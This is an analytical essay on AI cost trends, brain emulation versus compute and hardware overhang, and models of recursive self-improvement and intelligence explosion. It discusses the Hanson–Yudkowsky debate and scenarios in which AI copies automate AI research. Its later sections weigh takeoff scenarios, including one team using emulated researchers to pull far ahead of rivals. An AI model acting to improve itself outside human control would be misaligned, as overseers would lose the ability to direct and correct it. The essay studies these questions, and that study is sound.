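In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a METR chart that shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending per task. He divided the cost of a task at the horizon by the hours a person would need to do it, then compared the resulting hourly rate with a software engineer's $120 an hour.

Every agent has a spending level at which its cost per hour of task length is lowest. This minimum ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Above that level, cost rose faster than task length. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost of one attempt rose from about $10 to $240. That is roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long, which means cost grew as about the 3.3rd power of task length over this range.

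Eventually the curve becomes almost vertical. Ord marks the point at which 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%, and soon after that, extra spending achieves almost nothing. At the end of its range, o3 cost $350 an hour, so an attempt at a task of an hour and a half cost $525, and half of such attempts failed. An engineer would have charged $180 for the same task. An engineer's line on the chart is nearly straight, because eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one.

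Ord lists several weaknesses in this evidence. METR had only estimates of the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models, so their true costs may be several times lower. Some agents didn't submit their answers until the budget ran out, which distorts the ends of the curves. The data also cover few models. Ord considers them moderate evidence that the hourly rate at the frontier is rising. The evidence that each curve flattens seems stronger, since the flattening appears for all the agents and doesn't depend on comparing prices between companies.

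If people always use the newest model at its highest setting, their bills will rise. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-scoring model on their tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. In an extreme case, they report, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles.

Ord argues that recent gains in reasoning have come mainly from spending more on each answer, according to the summary of his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*. Gundlach and colleagues' results support him on science questions. Among the best-value models, the odds of a right answer on GPQA Diamond grew 3.7-fold a year, but only twofold at a constant price. Holding the price constant made less difference in mathematics, where it reduced the growth in the odds from 13-fold a year to ninefold. Redwood Research's *Distinguish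 between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that part of the growth in spending comes from models completing larger tasks. A week's work should take more tokens than an hour's, as it takes more of a person's time. Ord's hourly rate already adjusts for this, unlike a chart of total cost per task.

### The same ability at later dates

A million tokens from a model at the level of GPT-3.5 cost $20 in November 2022 and $0.07 by October 2024, according to a Stanford report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. The price fell by a factor of about 19 per year. An early Epoch AI study found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 per year, depending on the test and the score.

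Those figures are prices per token, so a reasoning model with a lower price can still cost more in total if it uses more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks and found that the model with the lower list price cost more in total in 21.8% of the comparisons, and 28 times as much in the worst case.

Gundlach and colleagues considered the number of tokens used as well as their price, which lowered the estimates. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on the mathematics test. The estimate for SWE-bench was 4.7, but it was based on so little data that the price might not have fallen at all. Epoch AI's reply to Ord also estimated that the price falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. Its example was FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Getting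 27% of them right took o4-mini about 43 million tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year.

In 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI repeated the exercise with five tests of mathematics, science and puzzles. They looked for the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, as Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes. On average, the cost fell by 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. Reaching one score on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 a question with o3 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell by a factor of only 1.8 a year between 2001 and 2025.

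*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Zhu fitted a single capability scale to 4,605 test scores and estimated that the price per token for models of equal capability fell about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

| Estimate | Price it follows | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, early study | Per token, to reach a score | 9 to 900 times |
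| Emberson and Roodman | Per question, cheapest model | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Per test, best-value models | 5 to 12 times |
| Zhu | Per token, all models on sale | 1.7 times |

The studies disagree mostly because they track different prices. Zhu averages the prices of all models on sale, including those few people buy, to produce a price index like those that statistical agencies publish. The prices of the cheapest models are more relevant to how little it takes to reach a given ability. But this difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data had prices per token that fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.3 a year.

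The measured rate of decline also depends on the period chosen. All of the decline Zhu measured came in 2025, mostly in the months when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano appeared, and the index showed no clear fall in the first seven months of 2026. For 56 models with recorded usage in 2025, a simpler version of the index fell by a factor of about 7 a year, or 21 when the most used models were given more weight.

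Zhu's figures for the price of a completed task are too uncertain to contradict the other estimates, though they are the most direct challenge to them. One version of the index rises from April 2025, another rises faster from September 2025, and a third falls from March 2026, but the intervals for all three include zero. The token counts behind the figures come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month, and they cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Emberson and Roodman's lowest prices. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result reported in the first version of the paper.

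### From prices to computation

Prices can fall even when the computation stays the same. Hardware accounts for part of the decline. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. That alone would lower prices by about a third every year, which is most of the decline in price per token that Zhu measures.

Shrinking profit margins can also lower prices. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at open models, which any company can offer, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in both science and mathematics. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they estimate that the same performance needs about 3 times less computation each year. Algorithmic progress in training has been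 estimated at a similar or faster rate, so a fall in the computation needed to run models isn't surprising. Developers have learned to train small models on the output of large ones, and to get the same answer with less reasoning.

Companies may also sell below cost to win customers, or give large buyers unlisted discounts. Zhu warns that list prices could therefore be far from cost. A shortage of capacity could instead raise prices, even while the computation per task kept falling. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce them only 3.4-fold.

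Training on the tests is harder to correct for. If a small model was trained on questions like those in a test, its score will overstate its ability and make that level of ability look cheaper than it is. Looking for the cheapest model with a given score makes this worse, because it picks out the models whose scores most exaggerate their ability. In Zhu's data, six of the nine benchmarks that could be checked behaved differently for newer models, as they would if the questions had leaked into training data. Dropping those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but when Zhu took each model's capability score at face value, it reduced the estimated decline in price from 59% a year to 32%. Epoch AI makes the related point that small models trained to imitate large ones do better on tests than in other uses.

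### How the curve moves

At a given date, the cost of running a single model rises slowly with ability at first, then steeply, up to a limit that more thinking cannot raise. Better models have higher limits. Across the models on sale, cost is roughly a power law in the odds of success, with each doubling of the odds multiplying cost by 3 to 16. The same cost grows exponentially with a model's score on the Epoch index, as it does with Elo ratings in chess. Zhu assumes this exponential form in a regression and estimates that one standard deviation of capability multiplies the price of a token by between 1.8 and 2.7 when all the benchmarks are included.

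The price of a given level of ability falls faster when that level is high or new. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year for models in the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores, but by a factor of only 1.7 in the lowest range, hardly faster than chips improve. Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a new level of performance falls 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) when a model first reaches it, and 32% a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. New abilities may be easier to make cheaper because nobody has yet tried. But Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that Emberson and Roodman find it plausible that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until competitors catch up. In that case, the early fall is largely in margins, and the threefold yearly saving in computation is a better guide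 to what the ability takes to run.

How fast the price falls strongly affects when an expensive ability becomes useful. Epoch AI imagines an AI that can build a complex piece of software, but only for $50,000. After two years, the price would be $500 if it fell tenfold a year and $2,000 if it fell fivefold. It would be about $5,600 if only the threefold yearly saving in computation continued, and about $17,000 at the 1.7-fold rate of the least capable models. Epoch AI also expects the price to stop falling at some point, because models below a certain size probably can't have strong general abilities, however well developers train them.

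## If a mouse brain can be emulated and a human brain cannot

Suppose researchers could faithfully emulate a mouse brain but not yet a human one. The time left until human-level AI would depend on what was still missing, and computing power may be the easiest part to supply. The extra computing power needed for a human brain therefore wouldn't be enough to show that human-level AI was decades away.

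### What a working mouse would settle

The economist Robin Hanson expects people to copy human brains into computers eventually. In *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, Lee (2011) saw no reason to think this would ever be possible, and thought Hanson had been misled by how easily one digital computer can emulate another. A working emulation of a mouse brain would largely answer Lee's objection, because mice and people have the same basic kinds of brain cell.

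The longer a mouse emulation stayed faithful, the more it would prove. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. They know much less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over hours, or how neurons grow new ones over days and weeks. An emulation that matched a mouse for ten seconds would confirm only the rules for fast responses. One that learned a maze and still remembered it a week later would also confirm the rules for slower changes, and researchers could probably reuse most of those rules for a human brain.

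The rest of the gap would be size, scanning and whatever is different about human wiring. The work of scanning grows with brain volume, which differs more between mice and humans than neuron count does. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. With electron microscopes, a mouse brain would take about 80 microscope-years (20 microscopes running for four years), so a human brain would take about 190,000. By one estimate, expansion microscopy with faster optics could cut this to 16,000. Better computers would help trace the neurons in the images, but they wouldn't prepare the tissue or run the microscopes.

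A human emulation would also be harder to check. Drugs that change how synapses work can alter a person's memory or mood, and an emulation with slightly wrong rules for synapses might have similar problems. Researchers could easily miss a change of personality in a mouse. Scanning also destroys the brain. If researchers found they had failed to record an important molecule, they could scan another mouse, but they couldn't rescan the same person.

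### Waiting for 1,200 times as much computing

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so emulating it in the same detail should take about 1,200 times as much computing power, or slightly more than ten doublings. If computers double in power every two to two and a half years, that would take 20 to 26 years. The computing power of the largest AI computers has been growing faster, by about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate it would take about eight years.

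The table adds two harder cases. The middle column assumes that human neurons have about 3.5 times as many synapses as mouse neurons, roughly in line with counts in the cortex. The last column assumes that human-level thought needs 1,000 times more computing than the number of neurons implies.

| Growth in computing power | 1,200 times | 4,200 times | 1.2 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 2.5 years | 26 years | 30 years | 50 years |
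| Doubles every 2 years | 20 years | 24 years | 40 years |
| 1.5 times a year | 17 years | 21 years | 35 years |
| 2.5 times a year | 8 years | 9 years | 15 years |

If computing power keeps growing exponentially, multiplying the requirement by 1,000 only about doubles the wait, because it adds ten doublings to the original ten. Even a very large error in estimating how much computing power human-level thought needs would therefore change the date by decades rather than centuries.

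The growth in the last row comes from bigger budgets as well as better chips. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, spending would have to rise about 50-fold over the eight years, or about 2,400-fold over the 15, to provide the rest. That might be possible if the mouse emulation ran on $1 million worth of hardware. If it needed a $1 billion machine, the machine in the 15-year case would cost about $2.5 trillion.

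A project that can immediately spend 1,200 times more does not have to wait. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest neurons would take about 20 GPUs, and a human brain about 20,000. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the mouse simulation would cost $40 an hour and the human one $40,000, which a large AI company could afford today. With the extra factor of 1,000, the human simulation would need 20 million GPUs. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026, so the simulation would use roughly half of them.

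The extra factor of 1,000 is hard to believe for an emulation, since a human brain uses only about 1,200 times as much energy as a mouse brain. It is easier to imagine for an AI designed from scratch.

This gap between mouse and human emulation would arise only if hardware were the last requirement to be met. Sandberg's *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) simulated 100,000 possible futures with random values for the computing required, the budget, and the progress of chips, scanning and neuroscience. Hardware arrived last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. When hardware comes last, working emulations of small animals give society plenty of warning, but when neuroscience does, the breakthrough can come suddenly after years of little apparent progress.

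Sandberg admits that the results mostly reflect his own guesses. When he used an older dataset of computer prices, hardware was the last requirement met in only 32% of futures, and neuroscience in 51%. The evidence from worms and flies also suggests that brain data will be the last obstacle. In that case, the hardware for a human emulation would probably exist by the time anyone had a working mouse emulation, and the main remaining obstacle would be microscopy.

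### Running slower

A project without enough processors to run an emulation at normal speed could run it more slowly. At a tenth of normal speed, the emulation needs only a tenth of the processing power. But it needs just as much memory, because the computer still has to store the state of every neuron and synapse.

The next table uses the earlier estimates for five-compartment neurons and assumes GPUs that each do 0.1 petaFLOP/s and hold 288 gigabytes of memory. Real GPUs would run slower than that, so the figures in the processing columns are minimums.

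| Speed of thought | GPUs for processing, synapses updated every 0.1 ms | GPUs for processing, updated when spikes arrive | GPUs for memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100,000 | 3,000 | 4,500 to 9,000 |
| One tenth | 10,000 | 300 | 4,500 to 9,000 |
| One hundredth | 1,000 | 30 | 4,500 to 9,000 |

With the wasteful method, slowing the emulation to about a tenth or a twentieth of normal speed greatly reduces the size of the machine it needs. Slowing it further doesn't help, because the machine still needs enough memory to hold the emulation. The efficient method is limited by memory even at normal speed, so slowing down doesn't reduce the machine's size at all. Sandberg had assumed instead that storage would be sufficient many years before processing was.

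The data could be moved to cheaper storage, but the emulation would then run very slowly. If the storage system could read 10 terabytes a second, and the computer had to read two petabytes for every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, one second of thought would take 23 days.

The idea of a slow first emulation goes back at least to 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) includes their posts and one by James Miller. Miller thought the first team would do best to rent its hardware, because it would need the machines only long enough to prove that the emulation worked. In his example, the proof takes a thousand hours, and $300 million rents about $3 billion worth of machines for that long. He guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person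 thinks in one, so the team would get the equivalent of a hundred hours of a person's thinking.

At $2 per GPU-hour, $300 million now rents 150,000 GPUs for a thousand hours, more than seven times the number of GPUs Schons gives for a human brain with simple neurons. By Miller's test, the money has been sufficient for some time, at least for an emulation with simple neurons, but nobody has the data needed to run one.

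The time GPUs need to exchange messages limits how much faster than a person a brain emulation can run. All the GPUs have to exchange messages before each new step, which simulates 0.1 milliseconds of brain activity. At a hundred times normal speed, they would have one microsecond per step, about as long as a message takes to cross the network and come back. One estimate puts the practical limit at about five times human speed. Adding GPUs wouldn't raise this limit much, because they would also have more messages to exchange.

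### How many copies can run

In the first months after someone builds a human-level AI, the world's stock of chips will hardly change. The number of copies that can run in that period is the available computing power divided by the computing power one copy needs. If a company has 10²⁰ FLOP/s and each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it can run 100,000 copies.

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* points out that if there is a hardware overhang, there will probably be many powerful systems as soon as there is one. *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) calls such a situation a "computing overhang" and suggests that AIs could soon outnumber people. If the software instead arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first system will be very expensive and stay rare.

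Language models come with an overhang almost automatically, because training one takes far more computation than running one copy. Each token takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, so chips that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days could process about 45 trillion in the next 100 days. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second writes about 300 million in 100 days, so the chips could run about 150,000 copies. The model's size doesn't affect this estimate. The estimate is rather optimistic, since chips write new text less efficiently than they process training text, but even if it were ten times too high, the chips could run 15,000 copies.

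Since the copies don't sleep, 150,000 of them would work as many hours as about 630,000 people with 40-hour weeks. They might still get less done, because some work has to happen in order. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) doubts that 10,000 researchers could achieve in one year what 1,000 could in ten.

If emulations arrived today, the overhang would be much smaller. Each human emulation would need 20,000 GPUs, so all the AI chips expected at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 of them, and 1% of the chips could run 20.

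In the extreme case, the first human-level system fills the largest computer in the world, so there is only one copy. Getting to a million copies would take about 15 years if the largest computers kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. If better methods also cut the computing needed to run each copy to a third every year, it would take about seven years.

The same division shows how computing needs that rise steeply with ability would limit minds above human level. The table starts with the 150,000 human-level copies and assumes the same chips throughout.

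| Steps above human level | Copies if each step doubles the running cost | Copies if each step multiplies it by ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| 3 | 19,000 | 150 |
| 5 | 4,700 | 1 |

If a mind costs ten times more to run with each step up in ability, the company can run 150,000 human-level workers, 150 minds three steps higher, or one mind five steps higher. It can't run a mind six steps higher at full speed, even if it knows how to design one. If running costs fell threefold each year, the company could move up one more step about every two years with the same number of copies. The value of a step depends on the scale used to measure ability, so the table doesn't show whether the company would be better off with the 150 or the 150,000.

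### Emulation and the speed of takeoff

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Sandberg used the idea of an overhang to argue about timing. They start from a common argument that human-level software will follow within about two decades once computers that match the brain are cheap enough. *Why early singularities are softer* explains what they think follows from this argument.

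If the software is easy to write, the first AI will appear as soon as anyone can afford the hardware, and it will use about as much hardware as its makers can buy. Any intelligence explosion would then start no faster than hardware grows. If the software is hard to write, the AI will appear long after there is enough hardware to run it, so huge numbers of copies can run at once. An early takeoff should therefore be gradual and a late one sharp, and it seems hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and gradual.

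The argument works well for emulations, which copy a design that evolution produced and don't need training from scratch. It works less well for language models, because it assumes that creating an AI takes the same hardware as running it. A company can use all its chips to train a model and then run 150,000 copies on them, so AI arriving early doesn't rule out an overhang.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson imagined emulation succeeding before any other kind of human-level AI. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner's lead would probably be no more than about a year, because information leaks and rivals can copy a working method. Teams would then cut the running cost by several factors of ten, easily at first and later with great difficulty. The economy would grow much faster, but no single team would take it over.

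Shulman thought one team might use its emulations to improve emulation once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one. He modeled the growth of knowledge, measured in researcher-years, as h × e, where h is the amount of hardware and e is the number of copies each unit of hardware can run. More knowledge raises e, which adds researchers, who produce more knowledge. He noted that steady growth requires a very particular relation between knowledge and e. Growth is very slow with much less hardware and explosive with ten times as much.

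Suppose it took 1,000 people five years to develop the first emulation, or 5,000 researcher-years. A million copies would do the same amount of work in under two days. But the chips of 2026 could run at most 2,000 copies, which would take two and a half years, and 1% of those chips could run only 20, which would take 250 years. Shulman's scenario therefore can't start without either a big overhang or a big fall in the computing each copy needs. He also imagined copies running a thousand times faster than people, but the delay in sending messages between chips seems to rule that out, at least for emulations that simulate every neuron.

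Hanson objected that a team that is good at making emulations isn't necessarily good at making them cheaper. The team also gives up rental income on every copy it uses for research, and rivals with money can invest in research too. Shulman replied that a team with a secret design gets far more research for each dollar than a rival that has to hire people. That seems right for as long as the design stays secret, so much of the disagreement is about how fast secrets leak.

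Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could cut the computing needed to run an emulation a thousandfold without understanding how the brain thinks, and said that anyone who did understand it could also make the emulations smarter. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. The simulation estimates support Hanson's view. Updating synapses only when spikes arrive and using simpler neurons together reduce the computing for a human brain from 10¹⁹ to 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, a factor of about 300, and neither change requires understanding how the brain thinks. But nobody knows whether a brain with such simple neurons would still work.

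Some people who have worked through these figures more recently doubt that emulation will matter much to takeoff. At $40,000 an hour, an emulated engineer would cost more than 300 times as much as the $120 an hour Ord uses for a human one. If the emulation ran at five times human speed, an hour's worth of thought would still cost $8,000. Even if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and took over the research, emulating a human brain would probably take more than a year, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and tissue takes weeks to prepare.

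The objection about price gets weaker the longer emulation takes. If a lack of data delays the first emulation until the late 2040s, when Schons guesses it might arrive, and a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year until then, the price falls from $40,000 an hour to about $5. It might fall much less, because memory improves more slowly than processing. In Sandberg's simulations, overhangs were largest when neuroscience came late. When hardware came last, $1 million bought at most one emulation, but it sometimes bought billions when something else came last.

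When people argue about copies now, they mostly mean copies of AI models. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* expects hundreds of millions of them to automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. That is over a thousand times as many as the 150,000 that fit on one company's training chips, so it assumes much more hardware, less computing per copy, or both. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that progress could plausibly keep speeding up even if the amount of hardware didn't grow.

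### Mathematics before mice

The original scenario assumed that machines would reach a mouse's level before they reached a human's. By 2026, AI systems were solving research-level mathematics problems and writing new proofs, but nobody had emulated the brain of a mouse, or even of a worm with 300 neurons. The largest brain that people could emulate was therefore a poor measure of AI's ability.

Hanson had expected emulation to come before ordinary AI. His *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* points out that ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation only needs a substitute for how single cells take in signals, change state and send signals out. Emulation also needs scans and fast computers, but simpler cells would make both easier to provide. In the parts of the brain that people have managed to imitate, such as the first stages of sight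 and hearing, the cells' job looks fairly simple. He therefore expected good models of cells to be simpler than good models of brains. He thought people who expected AI first were assuming that intelligence is simple and brain cells are complex.

Hanson may still be right about the cells. The fruit fly model reproduces some real brain activity with very simple neurons, and it mostly lacks measurements. His comparison assumes that engineers must understand something before they can build a replacement for it. Developers of language models didn't have to understand the brain, or even the models they were training. They had trillions of words people had already written, whereas neuroscientists have a few minutes of recordings from half of a worm's neurons. AI probably came first because text was easier to get than brain data, so we can't conclude much from the order about whether brains are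 simpler than cells.

Emulation is therefore a poor measure of how close AI is to human ability. Running a faithful human emulation would set an upper limit on the computing power needed for human-level thought, but a different design might need far less, so a failure to emulate a brain sets no lower limit. The waiting times in the first table are best read as estimates of when hardware would be powerful enough for this one method.

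Mice are still ahead of machines in some ways. A mouse can find its own food, build a nest, avoid cats and raise its young, and no robot lives for months in a hedgerow without being charged or repaired. The mouse learns all this in a life of about two years, or 63 million seconds, while Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a mouse takes in a lot through its senses every second and starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped. A mouse's brain also runs on about 0.02 watts, while a single AI chip draws several hundred.

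## Self-improvement when each step is harder than the last

An AI that can do AI research can help build a better AI, which can then do the research better. But each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. Progress speeds up or slows down depending on which of these effects is stronger. Naam argues that rising difficulty would nearly always be the stronger one, and his model is simple enough to work through by hand.

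### Naam's model

Naam defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumes that a mind of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. If difficulty grows as the square of intelligence, building that second mind takes 4 units of work. The second mind can do 8 units in the same time, enough to build a mind of intelligence 2.83, the square root of 8. Each generation's intelligence is twice the square root of the previous one's, so the sequence runs 1, 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and approaches 4, the level at which a mind can build only its equal.

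If difficulty instead grows exponentially, as e to the power of intelligence, each generation's intelligence is 2 plus the natural logarithm of the previous generation's. The sequence approaches about 3.15.

The first version of Naam's essay reached a different result. As Gwern quotes it, an AI twice as intelligent as its builders could design one "only 70% as intelligent as itself". Naam seems to have got the 70% by dividing the square root of 2 (1.41) by 2. That would be right if builders of intelligence 1 could build only a mind of intelligence 1, but in the example they had already built one of intelligence 2. The new AI's intelligence should therefore be twice 1.41, or 2.83, which is 41% more than 2. The revised essay says the new AI would be 40% more intelligent than its designer and the next one 19% more, with the gains adding up to a doubling.

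Naam concludes that there is no takeoff unless difficulty grows linearly with intelligence, or very close to it. But even when intelligence converges to a limit, that limit can be high. If difficulty grows as intelligence to the power 1.5, the limit is 8. At the power 1.2 it is 64, and at 1.1 it is 2,048.

### When earlier work counts

Naam's sequence converges because each generation has the same time and hardware as the last and starts again from nothing. A mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work and produces another mind of intelligence 4, which it could have got by copying itself. If it could add its work to the 16 units that went into building it, the total of 32 would be enough to build a mind of intelligence 5.66. The table compares starting again from nothing with adding to earlier work.

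| Generation | Square difficulty, starting again | Square difficulty, keeping earlier work | Exponential difficulty, starting again | Exponential difficulty, keeping earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.46 | 2.69 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 5.08 | 2.99 | 3.81 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 6.80 | 3.10 | 4.29 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 8.57 | 3.13 | 4.65 |
| Limit | 4 | none | 3.15 | none |

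Researchers mostly keep earlier work, because nobody has to rediscover a good design for each new model. Training is closer to starting again, since a new model often relearns much of what its predecessor learned. Naam was writing about design difficulty, but his assumption fits training compute better.

In the version that keeps earlier work, suppose that reaching intelligence I takes I^p units of research in total, and that an AI on fixed hardware does research at the rate I. Total research then grows at the rate I, so intelligence grows at the rate dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p. In the next table, intelligence starts at 1, and a period is the time the first AI would need to repeat all the research that led to it.

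| Total difficulty | Returns to research effort (r) | Growth | After 10 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I^0.5 | 2 | Runaway | infinite after 1 period | – |
| I | 1 | Exponential | 22,000 | 3 × 10⁴³ |
| I^1.5 | 0.67 | Quadratic | 19 | 1,200 |
| I² | 0.5 | Linear | 6 | 51 |
| I³ | 0.33 | Square root of time | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| e^I | 1/I, falling | Roughly logarithmic | 4.6 | 7.4 |

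The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times ability doubles when cumulative research doubles. Doubling the research multiplies I by 2^(1/p), so r is 1/p. Estimates of r for AI usually use software efficiency instead of I, because greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. A passage quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen* calls these outcomes a "software singularity" and a "software fizzle".

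Self-improvement that would fizzle on fixed hardware can still be rapid when hardware is growing. Naam notes that his reader's graph of these curves left out hardware that would become available over time, and Gwern makes a similar objection about fixed resources. If r is below 1 and AI does all the research, software efficiency eventually grows at r/(1−r) times the growth rate of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, software efficiency would also grow 3.3-fold a year with Naam's square difficulty, and more than a hundredfold a year if r were 0.8. With exponential difficulty, intelligence would rise by a roughly constant amount each year.

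The runaway case has a different problem, which is that nothing real becomes infinite. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. If AI did all the work of doubling computing speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. This requires the time for one cycle of self-improvement, which Ord calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 12 fit into a year, so growth can be extremely fast but stays finite.

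Testing could keep the time between AI generations long. Hertling imagines an AI that needs 10,000 computers to run and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. If each idea takes 12 hours to train and test, and the AI can test only one at a time, a single round takes 1.4 years. Ord expects automation to shorten the time between generations until it reaches some minimum. Progress would then be exponential but much faster than today, and would eventually level off. He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into each year.

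### Evolution, tiers and Intel

None of this establishes how steeply the difficulty of AI research rises. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asks about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more a mind improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself. In his earlier debate with Hanson, he compared this to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each splitting atom sets off 1.0006 others on average and dies away if it sets off 0.9994. The threshold at an r of 1 is similar. *Why AI may not foom* objects that the comparison doesn't show whether an AI's ability would double in minutes or decades.

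Yudkowsky's main evidence that returns need not diminish is human evolution. He argues that natural selection applied constant pressure without any insight and still reached human intelligence with no visible slowdown. In support, he cites the gap in ability between apes and people, which is much larger than the gap in brain size.

*Why AI may not foom* replies that education accounts for much of that gap. Evolution could also improve many things at once, such as the number of neurons, their connections and the mental algorithms they run. If the effects of these improvements multiply, intelligence could grow faster and faster even if no single part got easier to improve. An AI on fixed hardware can improve only its software, but that also has several parts, including data, architecture and training methods, and gains in these may multiply too.

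A better reason to doubt the argument is that evolution mostly added more neurons of the same kind. That resembles adding hardware, so it is weak evidence about how hard it is to find better software.

*Why AI may not foom* also illustrates rising difficulty with a list of every possible improvement to an AI, ordered from most to least helpful per unit of work. It divides the list into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. If each tier takes twice as much work as the last, the AI's ability doubles at a steady pace, because the AI is also twice as good at the work. Progress slows if each tier takes more than twice as much work as the last, and speeds up if it takes less than twice as much. In the growth equation, each tier takes 2^p times as much work as the last, so with Naam's square difficulty (p = 2), each takes four times as much.

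The essay then estimates the speed of steady growth. Suppose an AI matches the world's AI researchers in 2080, after 80 years of research. In its first year it adds one more year's worth, an improvement of 1.25%, so its ability takes more than 50 years to double. This assumes that every year of research adds the same amount, which has been far from true. Training methods have become three times as efficient each year, and an AI that only matched that pace would double its own efficiency in under eight months. However, growing research budgets helped people sustain that pace.

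Naam gives Intel as an example of a feedback loop that didn't explode. Tens of thousands of its engineers use computers to design better chips, which go into the computers they use to design the next ones, but the doubling time of chips stayed roughly constant. However, Intel's computers sped up only part of its engineers' work, whereas an AI that fully automated research would speed up all of it. Keeping up the pace of chip improvement did take ever more researchers, which supports Naam's argument.

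### Limits to growth

*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that AI will soon run into limits on compute, algorithms, data, scientific progress and the predictability of the world. It argues that any one of these limits is enough to stop exponential growth, just as bacteria stop multiplying exponentially when they reach the side of the dish. It predicts that AI will level off at roughly the ability of a very intelligent person who has memorised all human knowledge.

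AI computing capacity is still growing quickly, and a software explosion wouldn't need more chips. Both points weaken the essay's argument about compute, which is that Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is ending.

On algorithms, the essay compares AI to sorting, where a much faster method appeared three years after the first and later methods brought only small gains. The essay concedes that this is its weakest argument. One commenter objects, as Ord does, that people learn from far less data than AI does. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2's error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so AI methods haven't followed the pattern of sorting so far.

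The argument about data is stronger. Language models need exponentially more text for steady improvements, and developers have already used much of what exists. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, however, models can make their own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that work. The same is partly true of AI research, where an AI can change some code, run it and see whether the change helped, but it is much less true of biology.

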